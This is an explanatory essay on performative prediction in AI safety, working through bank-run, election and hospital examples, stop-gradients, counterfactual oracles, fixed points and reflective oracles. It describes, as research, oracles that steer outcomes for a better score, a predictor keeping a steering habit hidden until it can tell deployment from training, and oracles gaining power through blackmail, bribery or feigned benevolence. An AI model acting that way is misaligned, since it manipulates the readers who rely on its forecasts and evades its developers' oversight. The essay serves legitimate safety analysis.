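# Whether a predictor never rewarded for its influence will still use it

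## The question, with one worked case

In machine learning, a predictor is a system trained to give accurate forecasts, usually as probabilities. It may forecast events (will this bank suffer a run before Friday?) or text (which word comes next on this page?). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the models' training data to footage from a camera. The web, together with the scraping and filtering that turn it into a dataset, records the world from one angle, and a model needs some representation of that world to predict the footage well.

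People act on forecasts, and sometimes their actions change the event being forecast. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case and calls such predictions performative. The effect can be large and last for decades. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips, then became a roadmap that chipmakers kept to for fear of falling behind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

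A predictor usually learns from events its forecasts could not affect, but is then used where they can affect what happens. A capable predictor may well have the information that people will read its answer. Whether it will use that information, and for what purpose, is an open problem in AI safety, and a short calculation shows why.

### How training shapes a predictor

A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, the network receives a question and outputs a forecast p. A formula called the loss then compares p with the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the network makes forecasts in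 whatever way gave low losses on the training questions.

The worked case uses the squared error, (p − y)², also known as the Brier loss. Lower is better, and as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, always answering 50% gives an average loss of 0.25. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.3 and the network forecasts 0.3. If the event happens, the slope of the loss is 2(0.3 − 1) = −1.4, so training raises the forecast. If it does not happen, the slope is 2(0.3 − 0) = 0.6, so training lowers the forecast. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the two effects are equal (0.3 × 1.4 = 0.7 × 0.6), so on average the forecast stays where it is.

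The same holds for any true probability q. The expected Brier loss of forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and it is zero only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and it ranges from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin flip. A forecaster who cannot affect q can reduce only the first term, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the logarithmic score as another example. This score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models on text, so the point about influence applies beyond squared error.

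Recent forecasting systems often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and receives a numerical reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 2025 paper on a 14-billion-parameter language model, sets that reward to −(p − y)², the Brier loss with its sign flipped. Like the Brier loss, this reward is proper only if the forecast does not change q.

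### Keeping influence out of training

A training-only cut is any arrangement that keeps a forecast's effect on the world out of the training signal but leaves that effect in place once people use the predictor. It has three main forms.

The most common way to avoid rewarding a predictor for its influence is to train it on historical data. If the event is over before the predictor makes its forecast, the forecast cannot have caused it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 1,028 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site for real-world events. For each question, the model gave probabilities as of several dates before the resolution, searching only the news articles available by each date. The training program scored these probabilities against the known result. The paper's proof that this reward favours accurate forecasts assumes that the outcome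 does not depend on the forecasting policy, which is true for finished events but stops being true once somebody trades on the model's output.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes resolved events as a steady supply of automatic labels for such training. It also covers FutureWorld, a system that trains on questions that are still open and gives the reward when they resolve. In that system, timing no longer prevents a forecast from influencing its own outcome, so the influence stays out of the reward only if nobody acts on the forecast before the question resolves.

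A stop-gradient makes the cut inside the loss by passing a value through unchanged while making the training program treat it as a constant. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, a function that squares its input returns 9 for an input of 3, with a derivative of 6. With a stop-gradient around the input, the function still returns 9, but the derivative is 0. If a stop-gradient is placed around the part of a loss that describes how the world reacts to a forecast, the reaction still counts towards the size of the loss, but the gradient used for learning leaves out the forecast's effect on the reaction.

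Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* explains that ordinary supervised training on live outcomes has much the same effect, even when nobody intends it, because the outcome is recorded as a 0 or 1, and a recorded number has no derivative. The paper also warns that policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning that AlphaBet uses, reinforce a forecast according to the score that followed it, including any part of the score that the forecast earned by influencing the event. This is harmless on old questions, but it would undo the cut on live, published forecasts.

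A developer can also publish forecasts and score only the ones nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a random draw that occasionally hides an answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the event, scores the hidden answer and gives the reward, while answers that people read get no reward. The paper tested this on a small network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, a company earned a fixed amount. When the forecast was public, it earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to make 6 would make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. Over training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not. A public forecast of 10.5 for the company due to make 6 would have been exactly right, but training never rewarded accurate public forecasts.

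Each of these arrangements acts only during training. When the finished predictor is in use, its parameters are fixed, and there is no loss, no gradient and no hidden answer to be scored. A stop-gradient doesn't block information even during training, because it leaves every value unchanged. The finished network can compute how readers will react, if training happened to give it the ability. The essay *Partial Agency* makes the general point that indifference in a selection process does not imply indifference in the agents it selects.

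### A bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, a rush of withdrawals that can cause a bank to fail. Readers check the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The paper models the readers' reaction with a cubic curve, but a straight line makes the arithmetic easier.

Say that the probability of a run is 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast. If the newspaper publishes forecast p, the probability becomes

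f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The influence function f gives the probability of the event once forecast p is public. A published forecast of 0.2 raises the probability to 0.4, and one of 0.8 raises it to 0.7. The case compares three predictors, all accurate on questions where the forecast has no effect.

| Predictor | Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected loss | Forecast if unread | Expected loss if unread |
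|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to its influence | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Models its influence and reports a fixed point | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Steers for accuracy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The blind predictor predicts as if nobody will read its prediction. Its 0.3 would be right if that were true, but it is too low because publication raises the probability to 0.45. Its expected loss is 0.15² for the error plus 0.45 × 0.55 for the remaining uncertainty, or 0.27.

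The predictor that models its influence looks for a forecast that will still be correct after publication. Such a forecast is a fixed point, a solution of p = f(p). Here p = 0.3 + 0.5p has one solution, p = 0.6, although other influence functions can have several fixed points or none. At p = 0.6 the error term is zero, which leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The steering predictor picks the forecast with the lowest expected loss once the effect on readers counts. That forecast is the performative optimum. Substituting f(p) for q in the expected loss gives, after the squares cancel,

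p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p) = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected loss falls steadily as the forecast rises, so a forecast of 1 scores best. The newspaper announces that a run is certain, panic raises the true probability to 0.8, and the expected loss drops to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Yet this forecast is the least accurate of the three. It misses the true probability by 0.2, compared with 0.15 for the blind forecast and 0 for the fixed point. It scores best because the run has become easier to predict, and the fall in uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16 outweighs the 0.04 penalty for the error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more broadly that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when forecasts affect events.

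The steering predictor is driven to make the outcome predictable, and any alarm it causes is incidental. With a weaker reaction, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.375 and the performative optimum is about 0.333. The steering predictor therefore lowers its forecast, because a less likely run is easier to predict. The blind forecast of 0.3 also scores slightly better than the honest fixed point (0.2340 against 0.2344). So when a forecast influences the outcome, a good score is poor evidence that the forecast is honest.

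Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. If μ is the coin's original lean away from one half and ε is the strength of the influence, the forecast that ignores influence is 1/2 + μ, the stable one is 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is 1/2 + μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, the three forecasts are 0.70, 0.75 and about 0.83, and they coincide only when ε is zero.

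*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example with worse consequences. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without that care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which is just low enough that these patients don't get the extra care. Most of them then die, and the forecast's expected loss is 0.13. A forecast of 90% would save most of them but have an expected loss of 0.65.

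In the bank example, the probability of a run on unread questions is 0.3 whatever the forecast, so all three predictors answer 0.3 and lose 0.21, the uncertainty term alone. At that answer the upward and downward pushes from the gradient cancel, so training has no tendency to change any of the three. A developer who compared them on a million such questions would find no difference.

This assumes that the predictors can tell the two situations apart. A steering predictor that mistook a training question for a live one and answered 1 would lose 0.70 on average, and training would soon weaken the habit. Resolved questions may be easy to recognise as past. With Armstrong and O'Rourke's random draw, telling the situations apart is harder, because the predictor has to answer before anyone knows whether the answer will stay hidden. A habit of steering could survive that training only if the predictor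 didn't act on it until something distinguished real use from training.

A stop-gradient over published forecasts is different again because the influence remains in the data. For the original bank, the slope that reaches the predictor is 2(p − f(p)), or p − 0.6. It pushes the blind forecast of 0.3 up, pushes the steering forecast of 1 down and leaves 0.6 alone. When training reaches such a point is a question of convergence. The stop-gradient removes a slope of 0.5(1 − 2p). With that slope included, the total is −0.1 at every forecast, a constant push towards announcing the run. This form of the cut therefore favours one answer on the questions it covers, but it does not specify how the network arrives at that answer or what the network will do on other questions after training.

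### Modelling influence and steering

The predictors that give 0.6 and 1 both take f into account, but they use it differently. Modelling one's influence means taking into account, when forming a forecast, how publishing it will change the event. The fixed-point predictor does this to be right about the bank. Steering means choosing a forecast because of what publishing it will bring about. The steering predictor uses f to pick, among the futures its forecast could produce, the one that scores best. A predictor could also use f to steer towards calm banks or failed ones instead of accuracy.

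The whole design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) depends on this distinction. The predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own published answers as it would forecast anything else, with no stake in which effects occur. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) starts from the user's perspective. People consult a forecaster because they want its answer to influence them, so influence is not itself a defect. The danger is the forecaster's discretion over which answer to give. Even a predictor that gives only honest answers can have this discretion. When several fixed points exist, something has to pick one, and a predictor that picked based on the outcome it would bring about would be steering without publishing a false number.

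Others would prefer that the predictor not model its influence at all. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its forecast when choosing it. They regard this as the ideal for safety, since a predictor that ignores its influence cannot direct it toward an outcome. But such a predictor can be inaccurate. In the bank example, depositors who read a forecast of 0.3 face a risk of 0.45, and a stronger reaction would widen the gap. In their case for stop-gradients, Treutlein and Hudson prefer, among predictors whose forecasts do affect events, those that report fixed points, partly because true beliefs are a better basis for decisions. Blindness seems safer and modelling more useful, but the trade-off is only worth arguing about if developers can get one without the other.

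It is currently unclear whether they can get either on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues describe the difficulty for models that learn from historical data. The predictor's forecasts never influenced that data, so training gives it no incentive to account for its influence. The data also contains no cases where a forecast should have had an effect but didn't, so training gives it no incentive to ignore its influence either. Which predictor emerges depends on how the network generalises from one kind of question to another. This leaves two questions. Will a predictor never rewarded for its influence model that influence once people read its forecasts? If so, will it choose forecasts for their effects?

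## The regress of a forecast that depends on itself, from 1954

The forecast in the bank example was easy to compute because the fixed-point predictor had the influence function, which was a straight line. In general, a predictor that models its own influence faces a circular problem. Its forecast of the run depends on how depositors will react, and their reaction depends on the forecast they read. Starting from 0.3 and allowing for the reaction gives 0.45. But if depositors read 0.45, the better forecast is 0.525, and if they read 0.525, it is 0.5625.

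Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace economists' debate about this regress to Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory. In 1928 Morgenstern held that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. On this view better statistics would not help, because people, unlike the moon before an eclipse, can change their behavior in response to a forecast.

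### Solving for the forecast

Two papers from 1954 resolved the regress by treating the forecast and the outcome as unknowns in one equation, so the forecaster doesn't need to work out the reaction to each revised forecast in turn. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

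Suppose that 52% of voters favour a candidate before any poll appears, and that every point above 50 in the published forecast adds 0.2 points to the candidate's vote. A forecast of 52% would be slightly wrong, because publishing it would raise the vote to 52.4%, but a forecast of 52.5% would be correct. If voters rallied to the underdog instead, so that each point above 50 reduced the candidate's vote by 0.2 points, the correct forecast would be about 51.7%.

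A commodity market works the same way. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes the 1954 model, in which suppliers' price expectations depend on the public prediction P and affect the resulting market price p. The price is therefore a function of the prediction, p = R(P), where R plays the same role as the influence function f. A correct public prediction is a fixed point of R.

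When the forecast is a single probability p, such a forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The gap f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 at p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. A continuous gap must therefore equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1, and the forecast is correct there. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

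Continuity matters because a discontinuous f can jump from above p to below p without ever equalling it. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever the published risk of a run is 50% or more, and this always prevents the run, which is otherwise certain. The true probability is then 1 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0 after any other, so no forecast is correct and each has an expected Brier loss of at least 0.25. The intensive care unit in the previous section has the same kind of jump, so no published risk is correct there either.

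The proof works again if the regulator reacts more smoothly, but the forecaster may be no better off. If the regulator's chance of stepping in rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. But if the forecaster publishes 0.499, the true probability is 0.55, so missing the correct forecast by a tenth of a percentage point produces an error of about five points.

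The forecaster has to know the curve, even when it is gentle. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting were those of private prediction, where the forecast is not published. Palacio-Vera objects that finding the correct public figure requires knowing every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the announcement, so forecasters may never find the figure even if it exists. Jordan (1980) went further in *On the predictability of economic events*, using a model of general exchange under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 argument therefore refutes the claim that self-affecting forecasts must be wrong, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that a forecaster will find the right one.

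### A bank with three correct forecasts

Nothing in the proof limits the number of solutions to one. Imagine a bank with three large depositors. After reading forecast p, each of them independently withdraws with probability p, and a run starts if at least two withdraw. There is also a 10% chance that a run starts whatever they do, and a 10% chance that a government guarantee rules one out. The chance that at least two of the three withdraw is 3p² − 2p³, so

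f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

Setting f(p) = p and factorising gives

(p − 0.5)(p² − p + 0.125) = 0,

which has solutions at about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. If the newspaper publishes 15%, the depositors mostly stay calm and the risk is 15%. If it publishes 85%, they panic and the risk is 85%. Both forecasts are honest, and so is 50%.

The three fixed points differ in what happens after a small error. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow at many such banks, publishes that frequency next time, and repeats. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f, which here is 4.8p(1 − p). At the outer points the slope is 0.6, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.006 and keeps shrinking. At the middle point it is 1.2, so the same error grows to 0.012. A newspaper that starts at 0.45 moves to 0.440, 0.429 and 0.415, and settles at 0.146.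 One that starts at 0.55 settles at 0.854, and only one that starts at exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for models that developers repeatedly retrain on the data their last version produced. Retraining converges to a single resting point, which they call performatively stable, if the loss is suitably curved and the world's response is weak enough. For one probability under squared error, the condition on the response is that the slope of f stays between -1 and 1. The original bank, with a slope of 0.5, meets this condition. The three-depositor bank doesn't, because its slope exceeds 1 in the middle, and where its retraining ends depends on the starting point. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that several stable points are possible in general, although iteration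 usually finds one quickly if the response is smooth enough.

The number of correct forecasts depends a good deal on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. When hermits dominate, a higher forecast tends to lower the outcome, so the curve of outcomes against forecasts falls and, if it is continuous, crosses the line where the two are equal, p = f(p), exactly once. When trackers dominate, the curve rises and may cross the line several times. Palacio-Vera finds that in a population of trackers a correct public forecast can exist even where no correct private one does, because a public forecast makes itself true if everyone believes it, so the forecaster's problem is being believed.

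In the three-depositor case, the two outer fixed points tie under the Brier score. The expected loss at a fixed point is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the middle point and 0.125 at each outer one. A predictor that chooses only by accuracy would therefore avoid 0.5 but have no basis for preferring a calm bank to a failing one. The logarithmic score produces the same tie, because its expected loss is also the same for a 15% risk and an 85% risk.

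### Why a predictor cannot run a copy of itself

So far we have assumed that the predictor is given its influence function. A predictor in use has to work the function out by modelling the people who will read its predictions, and perhaps other systems that are modelling the same people. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the world it predicts probably contains people consulting predictors, including the predictor itself. The obvious way for it to learn what it will tell them is to run itself and check the output.

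The obstacle is time, not access to its own code, since programmers have known for decades how to write a program that contains a full description of itself. If a complete run takes T steps, and it includes another complete run plus at least one step to use the result, then T must be at least T + 1. No finite number satisfies that, so the program never stops. Likewise, a neural network with 100 layers cannot fit a 100-layer copy of itself into its first 99 layers.

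A method for working out what programs output without running them has a different problem. If the method always worked, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then returns the opposite of the predicted answer. This is a version of the liar paradox, and it has the same structure as the case of the regulator who prevents every bank run the newspaper announces.

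Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show how the problem arises between two players of Matching Pennies. One player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose differently. Each player has unlimited computing power and the other's source code. If each runs the other's program, both loop forever. If each could predict the other's fixed choice, one of them would always want to change. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any ordinary program will ever stop, doesn't help, because it cannot in general predict machines that also have access to it.

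### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues instead propose an oracle that answers a narrower question and sometimes answers at random. A machine may ask it whether the probability that machine M returns 1 is greater than p. M can be any machine that uses the same oracle, including the one asking. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any bias.

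A liar machine queries an oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, the machine's probability of returning 1 would be above 0.5, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making x equal to 1. If x were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is x = 0.5, where the machine returns 1 half of the time and the oracle may give either answer.

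The proof that an oracle can do this for every machine at once uses a relative of the fixed-point theorem from 1954, with randomisation replacing continuity. Where the oracle's required answer would jump from no to yes, the rule allows every probability in between, which fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line where the solution can lie. Randomising doesn't help the newspaper facing the regulator, because the regulator reacts to the number actually printed. A newspaper that tosses a coin between 0.49 and 0.51 is badly wrong either way.

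Randomising also doesn't solve the problem of multiple answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose actions with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. The three-depositor bank also has several answers if a machine stands in for it and samples its own probability through the oracle. One reflective oracle gives 0.146, another 0.5 and a third 0.854, and all three satisfy the definition.

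No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one is limit computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but with no known point at which the guesses stop changing. Reflective oracles are therefore an ideal to compare real predictors with.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the idea to prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that combines every computable hypothesis about a sequence of bits, giving shorter hypotheses more weight. In its standard form, the predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so they cannot include a world that contains the predictor itself. With a reflective oracle, they include every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts.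 Kusum proves that no such hypothesis can beat the predictor's total log loss, on any sequence of any length, by more than a fixed bound that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the hypothesis.

Suppose the ideal predictor publishes a forecast for a new three-depositor bank every day and sees each result. One hypothesis in its class is that a run happens with probability f(p) when the predictor publishes p. Since the advantage of that hypothesis is bounded, the squared gaps between p and f(p) have a finite expected sum, so the gap shrinks towards zero. The predictor learns to publish forecasts near a fixed point without anyone telling it that its forecasts affect the outcome. The bound doesn't determine which fixed point. The result also depends on the predictor seeing what happened after publication, and a predictor trained only on old questions doesn't get that data.

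### Prices for sentences, and agents that predict themselves

A second approach drops the oracle and lets the predictor's beliefs improve over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about programs, before it has time to prove or refute them. Each probability acts as the market price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

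*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, applies it to a series of statements of the form "on day n, the reasoner gives this statement a probability below 0.5". As with the regulator's bank, the event happens only if the forecast is low. The paper proves that the probabilities converge to 0.5. If they stayed below 0.5 by some margin, the statements would all be true and traders would profit by buying, while if they stayed above it, traders would profit by selling. The paper compares the reasoner to a person whose friend can read their beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The person's belief ends up so close to the threshold that they can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

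This helps a newspaper only a little. Each statement in the series is either true or false, so a probability of 0.5 is off by 0.5 every day, and the theorem shows only that nobody with limited resources can profit from these errors. The guarantees also concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if every probability a logical inductor assigns on day 23 is replaced with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor. The theory therefore does not constrain any particular forecast that someone might read and act on. The shorter paper adds that the algorithm wastes computing resources and does not make decisions.

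A more recent paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), studies agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. These agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes a description of the agent, whereas standard theory treats an agent's behaviour as separate from the environment it holds beliefs about. The agents learn what they tend to do from evidence, like everything else, so they never need to simulate themselves. Their predictions converge to the truth if the actual universe is among those they consider. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents of the same kind, and the paper uses reflective oracles to meet it.

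An agent that learns about itself in this way, and is uncertain about its own behaviour, can treat its choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. A forecaster that reasons this way might treat the number it is about to publish as evidence about what its copies are telling other readers. Meulemans and colleagues regard their agents as a theoretical model for current systems built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together. However, their agents choose actions for reward, which a pure predictor may not do.

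### Three shortcuts for a trained network

A trained network has no oracle and limited time, so if it models its own influence, it must approximate. It could learn to do so from text alone. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training data probably includes people reasoning about the future while allowing for the effect of their own predictions. They describe three ways a model might end the regress: follow the recursion only to a certain depth, assume a prior (a probability distribution held in advance) over its own output, or solve for a forecast consistent with itself.

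The three-depositor bank shows how far apart the answers can be. The first two shortcuts need a starting assumption. For the depth shortcut, suppose that depositors who read no forecast each withdraw with probability 0.4. The probability of a run is then 0.38, which the predictor uses as its starting point.

| Shortcut | Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected loss |
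|---|---|---|---|
| Follow two rounds of reaction, then stop | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.215 |
| Follow ten rounds of reaction, then stop | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.133 |
| Assume every forecast from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Assume every forecast from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Solve for consistency, outer points | 0.146 or 0.854 | 0.146 or 0.854 | 0.125 |
| Solve for consistency, middle point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

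If the predictor stops after a fixed number of rounds, its forecast is slightly wrong and depends on the starting point. In this example, more rounds bring it closer to 0.146. If the depositors had been more nervous, withdrawing with probability 0.6 before reading any forecast, two rounds would have given 0.66 and ten rounds 0.83. In both cases the depositors' original mood, not the predictor, determined whether the result was calm or panic, and the forecast amplified that mood.

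A predictor with a prior over its own output averages f over the forecasts it might publish, weighted by that prior. A flat prior gives 0.5, which is correct only because this curve is symmetrical, and is the least accurate of the three fixed points. A prior tilted towards low forecasts gives a low answer. Even a predictor that put all its weight on the two outer fixed points, with 90% on the lower one, would publish 0.217, a weighted average that isn't a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues don't think these two kinds of approximation are necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows how a network would arrive at its prior or what forecasts would follow.

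They consider a search for consistency more dangerous, because a predictor that searches over forecasts is close to one that selects outcomes. A predictor optimising for accuracy would favour stable fixed points that make the result easy to predict, or choose the performative optimum instead. For this bank, the performative optimum is a forecast of about 0.03 or 0.97, with an expected loss of about 0.097 and a true risk after publication of about 0.10 or 0.90, respectively.

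Readers may be unable to avoid fulfilling a harmful forecast. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model forecasts a fall in a share price, and the forecast causes the sell-off that confirms it. Every shareholder would prefer the price to rise, but each one who sees the forecast is better off selling. Depositors who read a forecast of 85% are in the same position. A predictor limited to honest, stable forecasts still has to publish either 0.146 or 0.854. Its choice could depend on the order in which it searches, the kind of bank most common in its training data, or a preference about which banks survive. Its expected score would be the same in every case.

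## Oracle designs and the first dispute over steering, 2012 to 2019

The choice between publishing 0.146 and 0.854 matters because depositors will act on whichever number they read. AI safety researchers came to this problem while trying to avoid the great harm that a superintelligent system acting in the world could do if its goals were slightly wrong. Some of them considered a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls such a system an Oracle AI and warns that even this narrow kind of AI is hard to control.

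An oracle's answer can change the world as soon as somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke list ways an oracle might gain power through its answers, including blackmail, bribery, feigned benevolence and subtly shifting events in its favour. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy also gives it an incentive to influence events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle that must give the answer most likely to come true, and is free to choose the wording, may pick wording that makes the answer come true. Its users often want the opposite. When they ask about future dangers, they hope for a warning that helps them prevent the danger, which would make the prediction false.

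### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its available answers would lead people to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward would give that answer to any question. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any incentive to give a useful answer.

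Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, is the design with the random draw that they tested on company profits. Each question goes through four steps.

1. The oracle receives a question about a measurable quantity F and produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether an "erasure" E happens. The probability of erasure, ε, is small.
3. If E happens, nobody ever sees o. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle the reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
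4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read o.

The expected reward for an answer is therefore ε times its expected score in the erased case. Since ε multiplies every answer's score equally, it has no effect on which answer is best. When E happens nobody reads o, so F cannot depend on it:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty under this condition. The best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A message that would persuade readers to release the oracle gets no extra reward, because if the draw hides the message, the automatic system scores it as a forecast, and if people read it, the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero.

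*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the real world, where people do.

For the newspaper's original bank, the counterfactual oracle makes the same error as the blind predictor, but it can't choose among self-fulfilling answers. The probability of a run if nobody reads the forecast also always has a single value, whereas the three-depositor bank has three correct public forecasts and the bank with the regulator has none. For the bank with the regulator, the oracle predicts that a run is certain. This forecast is useful because it prompts the regulator to step in and prevent the run, which also makes the forecast wrong.

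### What the design costs

The error matters more when readers take the forecast at face value. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 companies, the oracle predicted the profit each company would make if no one read the forecast, and publishing that prediction raised the profit by 30%. Profits without a published forecast ranged from 0 to 25, so a fully trained oracle's public forecasts are too low by up to 7.5, and their mean squared error works out at about 19.

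Another drawback is that the oracle gives useful answers only if people still run the test when the draw hides the answer. For example, doctors might ask whether a medical treatment will work. If they treat patients only on the oracle's advice, the automatic system has no result to measure when the answer is hidden.

The design also assumes that no other oracle fills the silence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. The effect can be large. Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle with its own 1% chance of erasure, and depositors react to whatever forecast they can find, as at the original bank. When one answer is hidden, the other is still in print 99% of the time. The first oracle's best answer becomes

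p₁ = 0.3 + 0.495p₂,

and the second oracle's depends on the first in the same way. Both settle at 0.594, almost exactly the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.6. At the three-depositor bank, the same arrangement would bring back three possible answers. A single draw that hides both forecasts at once would fix this, but rival newspapers would have to agree to share it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. People read each answer before the oracle is scored on it, so the oracle is still rewarded for self-fulfilling answers. They therefore recommend asking questions where announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. Asking who will win the election with a small bandwagon effect qualifies, because the candidate with 52% wins whether or not a poll appears. Asking whether a bank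 run will happen may not qualify, because announcing either outcome could make it the more likely one.

### What random hiding guarantees

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restated the proposal in machine learning terms. The oracle keeps learning while in use, from a randomly chosen subset of its questions, and its answers to those questions cannot affect the outcomes it learns from. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described the same arrangement in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. In his version, people label a random sample of cases after the system has responded to them.

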